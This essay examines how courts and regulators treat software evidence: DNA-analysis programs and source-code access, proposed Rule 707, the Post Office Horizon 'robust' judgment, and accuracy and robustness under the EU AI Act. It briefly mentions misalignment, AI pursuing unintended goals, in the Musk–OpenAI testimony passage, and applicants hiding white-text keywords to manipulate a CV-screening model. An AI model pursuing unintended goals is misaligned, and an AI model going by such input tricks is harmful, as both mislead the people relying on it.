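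A comparison with other software gave him better evidence. Cybergenetics had run the DNA data from Anderson's case through five unaffiliated programs, and each gave a ratio similar to TrueAllele's. Separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same coding mistake, though they could share a wrong assumption about how many people contributed DNA.

### Access to the source code

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court allowed a defendant's experts to examine TrueAllele's source code and records of its design, testing and bugs, under an order protecting its maker's secrets. The state still used the *Frye* test in criminal cases, and the defence wanted the material for a hearing on whether TrueAllele met it. The judges held that a defendant must first show a particular need for such access. They doubted that anyone could find that the program implemented its science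 properly without an opponent examining the code. New Jersey's courts had already dealt with a source code review for breath-testing machines.

*Gissantaner* did not address access to source code, because by the time of the appeal the defence had no complaint about its access to STRmix's code. Anderson did complain about access to TrueAllele's code, but lost. Bove accepted that source code "is not presumed to be flawless", whereas English courts have long presumed that computers work properly. But he held that *Daubert* requires only that the defence be able to test the method. The government had offered Anderson's lawyers a computer running TrueAllele, about 27,000 other DNA profiles, the algorithm, and a log of changes to the code. They could use these to look for wrong answers without knowing which line of code produced them.

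Anderson's side had argued that programmers make an average of "six errors per thousand lines of code", which would mean about 600 errors in a program of 100,000 lines. But that rate doesn't distinguish errors that affect a likelihood ratio from minor ones, such as a misplaced button on the screen. One of the defence experts had seen TrueAllele's code under a protective order in an earlier case, and at Anderson's hearing he identified no specific fault that affected its results.

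Anderson also argued that TrueAllele should meet standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and that computer scientists did not generally accept the software. Bove took no position on whether the engineering standards were a good idea, but held that their absence was not a legal ground for excluding the evidence. In assessing general acceptance, he counted specialists in interpreting DNA evidence but not computer scientists. He reasoned that if computer scientists were included, it would be hard to know where to stop, since most scientists use software.

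That worry is reasonable for a laboratory that uses a spreadsheet. It is less convincing for TrueAllele, because the program makes the inference that the state laboratory's analysts could not. DNA specialists can judge whether the method suits the biology and whether the tests came out well, but software engineers are better placed to judge which faults those tests would miss. Leaving out the engineers brings back the old difficulty under *Frye* of deciding which experts to ask.

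The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. *Pickett* concerned what the defence may see before a reliability hearing. Bove wrote that *Daubert* "is not a criminal discovery device" and pointed to other rules that require prosecutors to disclose evidence. A federal defendant with a specific reason to suspect the code might still obtain it through those rules.

### Rule 707 and machine output without an expert

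In both DNA cases, an expert presented the program's result and had to defend it. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that the rules have a gap when no expert does so. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he observes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

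Furman's committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The draft would apply Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if those requirements would apply to a human witness giving the same opinion. The committee's example, which the law firm Proskauer repeats, is an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

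The main argument for the rule is that a party shouldn't be able to avoid a reliability test by not calling an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it on the ground that AI output often works like expert testimony. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, the federal defender Nicole Owens said such evidence was already appearing in cases. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool's conclusions about patterns and relationships in those contents.

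The American Association for Justice objected that the rule was too broad because it might cover routine location data and surveillance footage. Others thought it too narrow because it would not address fakes whose makers deny using AI. The Department of Justice considered it speculative, and also redundant because Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. In testimony included in the January 2026 hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness complained that readers would have to work out how rules written for human experts apply to models and algorithms.

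The most awkward objection was that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence, as the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026). Parties can take a rule on how to admit machine output without an expert to mean that they don't need one. Of the 59 written comments the committee received by the deadline, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

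Furman's committee redrafted the rule in response. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice, and drops the exemption for simple instruments. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The new term may not narrow the rule much, because its definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans, which could include a route planner.

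Under the committee's draft explanatory note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case. They should also consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, a step Sutton and Bove treated as optional. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. The exception is when an expert can show how the system was trained and that the process has a low error rate, though the note does not specify which error rate.

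Even under the redraft, an expert could satisfy the judge before trial and never appear in front of the jury. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of companies and defence lawyers, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can properly test such evidence without an expert to cross-examine. The draft note acknowledges this concern and suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable.

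On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to study the rule further with technical experts and litigators rather than advance it or publish the redraft. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss, among other things, whether a rule was needed. The Standing Committee, which oversees federal rule-making, also took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the definition of AI.

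Bellin would instead treat AI statements as hearsay. With many exceptions, a witness generally can't repeat in court what another person said to prove that it is true. Bellin thinks this framework would sort good AI evidence from bad surprisingly well. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the law's remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's approach would at least exclude the officer's ChatGPT printout, which current federal rules might not clearly bar.

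### An expert on AI risk before a jury

Expert evidence about the dangers of AI poses another problem, because there may be no past cases from which to calculate an error rate. This came up in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. Musk called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent AI safety researcher.

Local News Matters reported that OpenAI tried to exclude Russell's testimony at a March hearing. The company did not dispute his credentials but argued that his opinions were personal views without an adequate scientific basis. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would probably let him testify. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her at least to bar Russell's view that AI matching or surpassing human abilities could threaten humanity's existence. The lawyer said Russell put this risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years, which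 would compound to about 10% to 26%. The lawyer objected that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their families. Musk's lawyers replied that they were not putting a number on the risk and cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that it existed.

A yearly probability of human extinction fits the *Daubert* factors badly. Such forecasts have no known error rate, because there are no past cases to check them against, and researchers disagree widely about the number. But *Kumho Tire* lets judges choose factors that suit the field. An expert can also explain how a system might come to pursue harmful goals, and cite relevant experiments, without giving any probability of disaster.

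On 30 April the judge ruled that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The judge had already told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," The Durango Herald reported. A court can exclude sound evidence that has too little to do with the dispute or carries too great a risk of unfair prejudice, so the ruling does not amount to a finding that the science of AI risk is unreliable.

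Russell testified the following Monday. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* reports that he told jurors about cybersecurity threats, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), and a winner-take-all race between companies. He was Musk's only expert on the technology itself. eWeek judged that his evidence gave jurors a serious way to think about that race but did not, on its own, show that OpenAI had broken a specific founding commitment.

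## "Robust" as a courtroom defence: the Post Office Horizon judgment

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Between 1999 and 2015, they reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon (Mayer Brown, *Technology in disputes*, 2025). The Post Office, which brought many of these prosecutions itself, accepted that Horizon was imperfect but maintained that it was "robust". In 2019 the High Court had to decide what "robust" meant and whether Horizon fit that description.

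### The shortfalls and the trial

The Post Office introduced Horizon, a system run by Fujitsu, across its branches in 2000. Horizon recorded what customers bought, paid in and took out, and at the end of each trading period of four or five weeks it calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less, the difference was a shortfall, which they had to pay ("make good") or ask for time to pay ("settle centrally"). Settling centrally could mean deductions from their pay for a year. A shortfall could come from theft, a typing mistake at the counter or a fault in Horizon, and the figure on the screen did not show which.

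Alan Bates and nearly 600 other current and former subpostmasters sued the Post Office for about £18.7 million, not counting general damages. By mid-2019 the two sides had spent about £27 million on the case. The criminal convictions were not before the court. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the judge, Peter Fraser (2019), answered 15 questions about the system that the parties had agreed in advance. Under Issue 3, he had to decide to what extent Horizon was "robust" and "extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls in branches". Two IT experts gave evidence on this issue, Jason Coyne for the subpostmasters and Robert Worden for the Post Office.

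### Defining the word

The Post Office had said publicly for years that no computer system is perfect but that Horizon was robust. Such a claim is hard to refute with examples of faults, because it already allows for some. In its written defence, the Post Office also conceded that bugs had produced wrong balances in some branches, but relied on "robust controls" and "robust systems" that it said would catch and correct the errors.

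At the end of the trial Fraser asked each side to point to its definition of "robust". The subpostmasters' lawyers said they found the word difficult to define except through the rest of Issue 3, which would make a robust system one that was extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls. They complained that the Post Office used the word more as public relations than as a performance standard. The Post Office's lawyers asked for time, and submitted after the trial that the meaning was a matter for expert opinion and that the IT industry had a well-established concept of robustness. Fraser did not accept that experts decide what words mean, though he agreed that industry usage was relevant. He found it "mildly surprising" that the Post Office relied so heavily on Worden's reading of a word it had been using for some years before Worden was involved.

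Coyne had defined robustness as "the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions", and in particular to perform correctly in any scenario, including when someone enters invalid data. Worden, the Post Office's own expert, called this inadequate. In his view, engineers make a system robust against specific threats, such as power cuts, hardware failures, user errors or fraud. He would assess Horizon's robustness by how many of these threats it dealt with and how much risk each still posed. The Post Office then offered its own definition, based on how effectively a system manages the risks of its inevitable imperfections and their consequences, but said it could also accept Coyne's.

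Fraser found no material difference between the experts' definitions. In paragraph 54 he described robustness as an engineering concept meaning the ability of any system to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, and said that a robust system is "strong and effective in all or most conditions". He adopted the Post Office's wording about managing imperfections and added that robustness does not mean perfection. He rejected the subpostmasters' version because being unlikely to cause shortfalls is a consequence of robustness, not its meaning. Machine-learning researchers use the word more narrowly, for stable performance under specified changes to the input.

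As worded, Coyne's definition was stricter, since a system that performs correctly in any scenario would be close to perfect. But he had signed a joint statement with Worden that "robust" does not mean infallible, so Fraser was probably right that Coyne and Worden meant the same thing.

The shared definition of "robust" in paragraph 54 does not specify how much leftover risk is too much, so Coyne and Worden could both accept it and still disagree about Horizon. Coyne thought the system was not robust, because bugs had created discrepancies in branch accounts, internal checks had failed, and the system did not reliably detect either bugs or typing mistakes. Worden's preliminary opinion was that it was "highly robust". The Post Office never attached a figure to Horizon that someone could check, as an engineer does by saying that a bridge is robust against winds of 150 km/h.

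The experts for both sides did agree that Horizon was "relatively robust" compared with other computer systems they had experience of, and that it had generally improved, partly because the Post Office had found bugs in live use and fixed them. Their agreement made this the Post Office's best evidence on Issue 3. The comparison is useful to a company choosing between suppliers. It is less useful to a subpostmaster whom the Post Office is asking for £1,000, because other large systems also make mistakes and most of their owners don't prosecute people on the basis of a balance. The fixes are not much reassurance either, because each bug may have been discovered only after somebody's accounts were wrong.

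### Countermeasures and who paid for them

Much of the Post Office's case depended on countermeasures, which prevent errors or limit the damage they do. Several were in the software. Horizon grouped everything a customer did in one visit into a "basket" and rejected any basket in which sales and payments did not cancel out. If a power cut interrupted the transmission of a basket, the central database triggered a resend of the whole basket. Numbering and digital signatures were meant to reveal missing or altered baskets.

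Other countermeasures relied on people to catch errors. Post Office staff compared Horizon's records with those of banks and other clients, and could issue a "transaction correction" when they found a mismatch. Subpostmasters were expected to notice wrong entries on the screen and to count their cash every day. The list of issues defined the Horizon system as hardware, software and communications equipment. Both sides agreed that transaction corrections were not part of that system, and Fraser treated the subpostmasters' checks the same way. But the experts had also agreed that a system's robustness depends on "the processes around it". "Horizon is robust" could therefore refer to the computer system alone or to the system together with the people who corrected its errors, and the second claim is much easier to defend.

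Worden distinguished between lasting and transient effects on branch accounts, and counted an error as transient if somebody later corrected it. Fraser objected that this ignored what happened before the correction. If none arrived by the end of the trading period, the subpostmaster had to pay the shortfall or owe it. This happened with the Suspense Account bug, which the Post Office admitted. The Post Office's defence stated that no subpostmaster was "ultimately held responsible" for the resulting shortfalls, but some had first made them good or settled centrally, and got their money back later.

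The Post Office's auditors, Ernst & Young, recommended in 2011 that it tighten control over changes to the software. Minutes of its risk committee from September 2013 record that one outstanding measure, concerning how Fujitsu communicated changes, would cost over £1 million and was not proportionate to the risk. Coyne accepted that the measure did not concern fixing a bug, but Fraser held that it was relevant to robustness. The committee's decision may have been defensible if the Post Office counted only the risk to itself.

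Worden also argued that many tiny bugs were unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because money wrongly taken from a branch would surface elsewhere. He had overlooked the Post Office's suspense account, where it was likely to end up. When the Post Office could not work out who was owed a surplus, it held the money in this account and after three years could credit it to its own profits. The investigators Second Sight had reported substantial credits of this kind, and Worden admitted in the witness box that he had read their report without spotting the point. Fraser considered this omission enough by itself to undermine Worden's evidence on the issue.

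The amount of manual repair work was also in dispute. Fujitsu disclosed that staff were manually closing more than 10,000 mismatched transactions a week. Coyne, who had designed banking systems, said he had never seen intervention needed on such a scale, and Fraser agreed that a robust system should not have so many. The figure is less damning as a proportion of the roughly 48 million customer transactions a week, at about one in 4,800, and Fujitsu said that in one large category the usual cause was a banking message that failed to arrive. Catching many errors can mean that the checks work, but it also means that the accounts depended on those checks, and a subpostmaster could not see which errors they had missed.

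### The calculation that required 50,000 bugs

Worden also tried to show with arithmetic that bugs could not explain the subpostmasters' losses. He started from the Suspense Account bug, which he took to have occurred 16 times, and assumed there were others like it, each costing a branch about £1,000 every time it occurred. He then calculated how many such bugs Horizon would have to contain to cause the losses.

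| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly branch accounts over 19 years | 13,560 branches × 12 × 19 | About 3 million |
| Adjustment because the claimants' branches were smaller | 3 million ÷ 0.37 | About 8 million |
| Chance that one such bug hits a given claimant's branch in a given month | 16 ÷ 8 million | 2 in a million |
| Bugs needed to raise that chance to one in ten | 0.1 ÷ 0.000002 | 50,000 |

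The experts had found far fewer than 50,000 bugs, and Worden said no commercial system with that many serious bugs could go live. He concluded that any claimant who blamed Horizon for a £1,000 shortfall in a particular month was very unlikely to be right.

The multiplication is sound. Fraser questioned adding together the chances for separate bugs, though he said this played no part in his rejection of the result, and doing that step exactly only lowers the answer from 10% to about 9.5%. The calculation gives the chance that a bug affects a random branch in a random month, but the court needed to know how likely it was that a bug had caused a shortfall that had already appeared and that nobody could explain.

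These numbers can be very different. Post Office branches handled about 48 million customer transactions a week in 2017, which at a constant rate comes to 48 billion in 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. Suppose the system makes one accounting error in every ten million transactions. Most people would call that robust, but it produces 4,800 errors. (Volumes were lower in earlier years. Worden's own average of 6 million a day would give about 36 billion transactions and 3,600 errors.) If each of the 4,800 errors falls in a different monthly account, the chance of an error in an account picked at random is about one in 640. Now suppose that theft and human mistakes cause another 43,200 unexplained shortfalls over the same years. The computer would then have caused one unexplained shortfall in ten. Worden required 50,000 bugs for that same one-in-ten chance, but at 16 errors per bug, 300 are enough.

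His figure was so high because he required errors in a tenth of the claimants' months and assumed that other branches had them at a similar rate for their size. Fifty thousand bugs occurring 16 times each would cause 800,000 errors. At £1,000 an error, they would have cost the network £800 million, whereas the claims before Fraser came to £18.7 million.

Fraser rejected the exercise as "wholly flawed", mainly because of two of its assumptions. Worden had assumed that bugs affected branches at random, but the Dalmellington bug seems to have affected only outreach branches, of which there were relatively few, and another bug affected only foreign exchange transactions. He had also treated the claimants as a random sample of subpostmasters with small branches, although they had joined the lawsuit because they believed that Horizon had damaged their accounts.

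Because the claimants were selected in this way, the average for the whole network is not evidence about them. But the selection doesn't prove that they were right either. Subpostmasters who had lost money through an assistant's theft or their own mistakes might also sincerely have blamed the computer, and in the worked example above there are nine of them for every victim of a bug. Even if all 4,800 errors had fallen on claimants, they would account for only £4.8 million, about a quarter of the sum claimed.

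There was also direct evidence against the theory. A Fujitsu witness, Torstein Godeseth, accepted that the Dalmellington bug had probably been in the system from 2010 until its discovery in 2015, and it had affected real accounts. Under Worden's reasoning, such an effect would have been overwhelmingly unlikely for any branch that complained. Part of his argument was also circular, because it relied on Horizon's "good in-service record", which the trial was supposed to establish.

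Fraser wanted the experts to read Fujitsu's records of individual faults and work out how each had affected branch accounts, as Coyne had largely done. A joint statement by the two experts put the number of bugs with strong evidence of lasting effects at between 12 and 29. The Post Office's lawyers had some success against Coyne in cross-examination. Asked for his own upper figure, he said 13, changed it to 21 after lunch and then settled on 22. Fraser accepted his explanation that he had miscounted a table under pressure, and that some of the 29 related to other issues. The exact number is uncertain, but even the lowest figure was 12, which was probably Worden's.

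Fraser also said that he would have refused permission for any expert statistician, because he thought statistics did not help to resolve the issues. That seems too sweeping. A statistician could have told the court early on that Worden had calculated the wrong probability. Calculating the right one would have required counting how often investigators traced unexplained shortfalls to each cause. Fraser had a stronger point here. Fujitsu did the investigating, and he found that it recorded user error as a catch-all and rarely ruled it out. A count based on those records would have made the software look reliable whether or not it was.

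### Three versions of Horizon

The Post Office had used "robust" to describe a system that changed over about 19 years, and Fraser assessed each version separately. He found that the original, Legacy Horizon, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". The first online version, HNG-X, was better but still had a significant number of bugs and did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. Only HNG-A, in use since 2017, was far more robust. He also found that bugs could cause shortfalls and had done so many times. All the convictions that Mayer Brown counts date from 2015 or earlier, so the Post Office obtained them before HNG-A was in use.

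The trial also disproved an assurance about remote access. Richard Roll, who had worked for Fujitsu, said that its staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely. Worden wrote in his first report that he had "established" that Roll was wrong. Fujitsu's own witnesses then corrected their statements and accepted that remote access without the subpostmaster's knowledge was possible. Worden had taken Fujitsu's account as true, including what he heard from Gareth Jenkins, an engineer who never gave evidence at the trial. He did not change his opinions after the Fujitsu witnesses he had relied on were cross-examined. Remote access bears on whether Horizon was "robust" because several of the countermeasures were supposed to guarantee that the central record matched what happened at the counter.

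### The presumption that computers work

Establishing all this took hundreds of claimants, two experts and access to thousands of Fujitsu's fault records. In its written defence, the Post Office had argued that it had no reason to disclose documents about bugs and that Fujitsu's Known Error Log was outside its control. It also said that, to the best of its knowledge, nothing in the log could affect a branch's accounts. A subpostmaster alone in a criminal court had far less to work with and started at a legal disadvantage.

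The law was once stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set conditions for using a computer record in a criminal case. According to Baroness Chakrabarti in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the party relying on the record had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was operating properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which had argued that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from data entry mistakes. The Dalmellington bug, which went undiscovered for about five years, is a good counterexample.

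After the repeal, courts relied on a rebuttable common-law presumption that the computer had worked. According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence*, once someone shows that the software may not have been functioning correctly, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that it was. The prosecution therefore still carries the burden of proof in theory, but the defendant must first find evidence of a fault. In the Horizon cases, that evidence was in the records of the prosecutor's contractor. Chakrabarti told the Lords that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. The easiest defence for subpostmasters to offer was that the figures were wrong and they did not know why, which gave a court little reason to doubt the computer.

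Lawyers and engineers also disagree about whether the presumption makes sense for software. Presuming that a well-understood instrument was working is easier to justify than presuming the same of a program with millions of possible states. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, writes that technologists and computer scientists accept no presumption "that all software processes are reliable". Fraser's definition of robustness also counts against such a presumption, since it treats imperfections as inevitable. A court that presumes correct output from such a system is presuming that the countermeasures worked on the day in question.

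Parliament quashed convictions from the Horizon years by statute in May 2024 but did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the government published a call for evidence, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Computer Weekly reported that the minister responsible, Sarah Sackman, warned against a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. A Horizon shortfall is plainly generated, because the software calculated what the branch ought to hold. The list of transactions used in that calculation looks more like a recording, but some of the bugs duplicated or lost entries in it, so the distinction could be hard to apply in the kind of case that prompted the reform.

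The main argument for keeping the presumption is practical. The previous government told the Lords in April 2024 that "almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent", and that changing the burden of proof could hold up prosecutions. Baroness Kidron used the same fact to argue for change. In a speech reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, she asked how computer evidence can be allowed to remain above the law if it is going to be everywhere. Both have a point. Requiring a certificate for every phone record and parking ticket would waste a great deal of time, because very few of those records are in dispute.

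Peers tried twice in early 2026 to end the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill. Their first amendment, in February, would have brought back section 69. The second, in March, met the practical objection better. It would have allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it or the court thought no reasonable challenge was possible. Otherwise, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, read out comparisons that the minister, Baroness Levitt, had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He remarked that criminal justice still functioned in those countries. These are a minister's one-line summaries of complicated systems,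 but they count against the idea that a stricter rule is unworkable.

Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments. The Parallel Parliament record of the March debate shows that Arbuthnot had left a meeting with Levitt believing she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, though he said this left in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. He also asked for changes to the civil rules. Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Lord Beamish said in the same debate that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, a faulty program that some branches had used before Horizon.

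According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts are meant to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business documents. Where a machine's statement depends on information from a person, section 129 requires proof that the information was accurate.

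Better compliance with section 129 would help when someone typed in the wrong figure. It would do little about a bug that entered a correct figure twice, because the section covers only what went into the machine. The March amendment would have covered that case by letting a defendant challenge the reliability of the output itself. The committee was worried about requiring proof in every case, but the amendment would not have done that.

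Even the modest version is not yet in force. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made in June and most of which took effect on 5 October, do not change Part 20, where the draft belonged. The Victims and Courts Bill has become law without either amendment. In late 2026, a defendant in an English criminal court who thinks the software is wrong still has to find some evidence of it before the prosecution must prove anything about the software.

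## "Robust" and "accurate" as legal requirements: the EU AI Act

The Post Office chose to call Horizon "robust", but no statute required the system to be robust. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes robustness and accuracy legal requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Machine-learning researchers already had working definitions of both words, but the Act uses the words more broadly and leaves most of the detail to technical standards. By late 2026, the standards bodies had not finished the standards for accuracy and robustness.

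### How researchers define the words

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to give the correct answer despite small changes that someone has made to fool it. Suppose a model f assigns a label to an image x, and the correct label is y. The model is robust at x, within a bound ε, if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any one pixel. If ε is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, each pixel may become up to 8 levels lighter or darker. Researchers report the share of test images on which the model is robust.

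The word "every" makes this hard to establish, because a grey image of only 1,000 pixels has about 17^1,000 permitted versions. Researchers usually run an attack, a program that searches for a change that makes the model give a wrong answer. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust at that image, but a better attack might succeed where one has failed, so a robustness score based on attacks is an upper limit. Formal proofs avoid this problem but depend on restrictive assumptions, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues note in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025).

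A distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data its developers trained and tested it on, which can happen without anyone intending it. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of image-recognition systems that fail on objects under new lighting, from a new viewpoint or against a new background. A model is robust to a shift if its performance drops only a little.

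Robustness to attack and robustness to new data need different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of programs that read medical images. One team tested a kidney-cancer model against six kinds of attack. The other trained a tuberculosis model on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Either team could call a good result "robust", but a model that passed one kind of test might still fail the other.

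Statistical accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It is misleading when one possible answer is rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 moles are melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, and three programs examine them all. The inert program never flags anything, the cautious one flags many moles, and the selective one flags only the most suspicious.

| | Inert | Cautious | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
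| Melanomas found (recall) | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 0 | 499 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 98.9% |
| Flags that are right (precision) | no flags | 3.5% | 10.7% |

The inert program has the highest accuracy but is useless. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a real skin-cancer app that claimed 99.8% accuracy. The news headline it cites gave that figure only for accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which probably means how often an all-clear is right. The inert program would score 99.8% on this measure too.

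### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The duty falls on providers, the companies that develop the systems and market them. Most providers may assess their own compliance, though some systems need an outside assessor. In either case, the provider must document which metrics it used, why they suit the system, and how accurate it expects the system to be, overall and for relevant groups of people. It must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

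The Act does not define accuracy. When the European Commission asked standards bodies to write standards for the Act, it explained that accuracy means the system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", and told them not to confuse this with statistical accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the legal term as a broad term for how well a system performs its function. Under this reading, the inert program is inaccurate because it cannot perform its task at all, but it remains unclear whether the cautious or the selective program is accurate enough. A provider could truthfully declare "98.9% accuracy" in its instructions without having shown that the system is accurate in the legal sense.

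"Robustness" in Article 15 is closer to the engineering meaning in the Horizon judgment than to either research definition. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with it. The article mentions backups as one way to achieve this, so a provider could improve a system's robustness by adding a spare server, without changing any of the model's answers. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also limit the risk that biased outputs distort what the systems learn next.

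The Act treats most of what researchers call adversarial robustness as a matter of cybersecurity, not robustness. A separate paragraph of Article 15 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and explicitly includes inputs designed to make a model err. If an AI system that ranks job applications misjudges a CV because a faulty scan garbled it, the failure concerns robustness, but if an intruder altered the file to mislead the system, it concerns cybersecurity. The case is harder to classify when applicants hide keywords in white text on their own CVs, because they were entitled to submit the files.

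A research paper that reports high adversarial robustness is therefore mainly evidence about the Act's cybersecurity requirement. A lawyer who cited it to show "robustness" would be relying on the wrong paragraph of Article 15, and the paper might not cover faulty scans.

### Where the terms stay vague

Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. They start from the intuition that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output, and show that applying it requires choosing which changes count, which aspect of performance must stay stable, and how far it may fall. Europe has adopted a technical report on neural networks that avoids these choices by defining robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system does.

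One suggestion is to ask which aspect of a system's performance must be robust, and to what. A video filter for children should let through only harmless videos, even if it also blocks some good ones. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may tolerate false alerts. Attacks matter a great deal for a self-driving car and perhaps very little for a forecast of how a virus will spread. Specifying these details makes "robust" a claim that someone can test.

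For accuracy, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that they regard as partly moral: which metrics to use, how to combine them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. The first two choices affect how the three melanoma programs rank. The cautious program scores higher than the selective one, 92.5% to 79.5%, on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas found and the share of harmless moles cleared. The selective program scores higher, 0.18 to 0.07, on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Both metrics are common, and a provider could defend using either.

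A developer can make the underlying judgment explicit by deciding how many false alarms, U, are as bad as one missed melanoma. Measured in false alarms, the errors then total 20U for the inert program, 2U + 499 for the cautious program, and 8U + 100 for the selective program. The inert program is best if U is below about 8, the selective program is best from there to about 66, and the cautious program is best above that. Plain accuracy amounts to setting U at 1, which few patients would accept. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people reject any such number, because setting one means weighing a death against the efficiency of a health service.

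The choice of test data can hide a failure that affects only some people. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients are women and a tenth have dark skin. A test set of 1,000 patients can match both proportions and still include only five dark-skinned women, when about 50 would be representative. Even if the program got all five right, its error rate for dark-skinned women could be as high as about 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Developers often have several photographs of each patient. If they put some in the training data and others in the test set, the program may do better in the test than with new patients.

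The accuracy threshold depends on what the system is for. A program that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should arguably do better than dermatologists. One that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer could be useful at a lower level if it adds to the doctor's judgment. Even a standard of "as good as a human" requires someone to decide whether to compare the program with the average doctor or the best one.

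### Deriving a pass mark

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a way to turn "appropriate" robustness into a number. They want software to check a system against the Act's requirements every time its operator deploys a new version, so they need a test that it can pass or fail. Their formula is

pass mark = max(floor, baseline − tolerated loss)

The baseline is the level of robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is how far the provider says performance may fall below that claim. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard.

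The table applies the formula to a chatbot that resists 91% of a set of attacks, using invented values for the other numbers.

| Claimed baseline | Tolerated loss (points) | Floor | Pass mark | Result at 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 90% | 92% | Fail |
| 95% | 6 | 90% | 90% | Pass |
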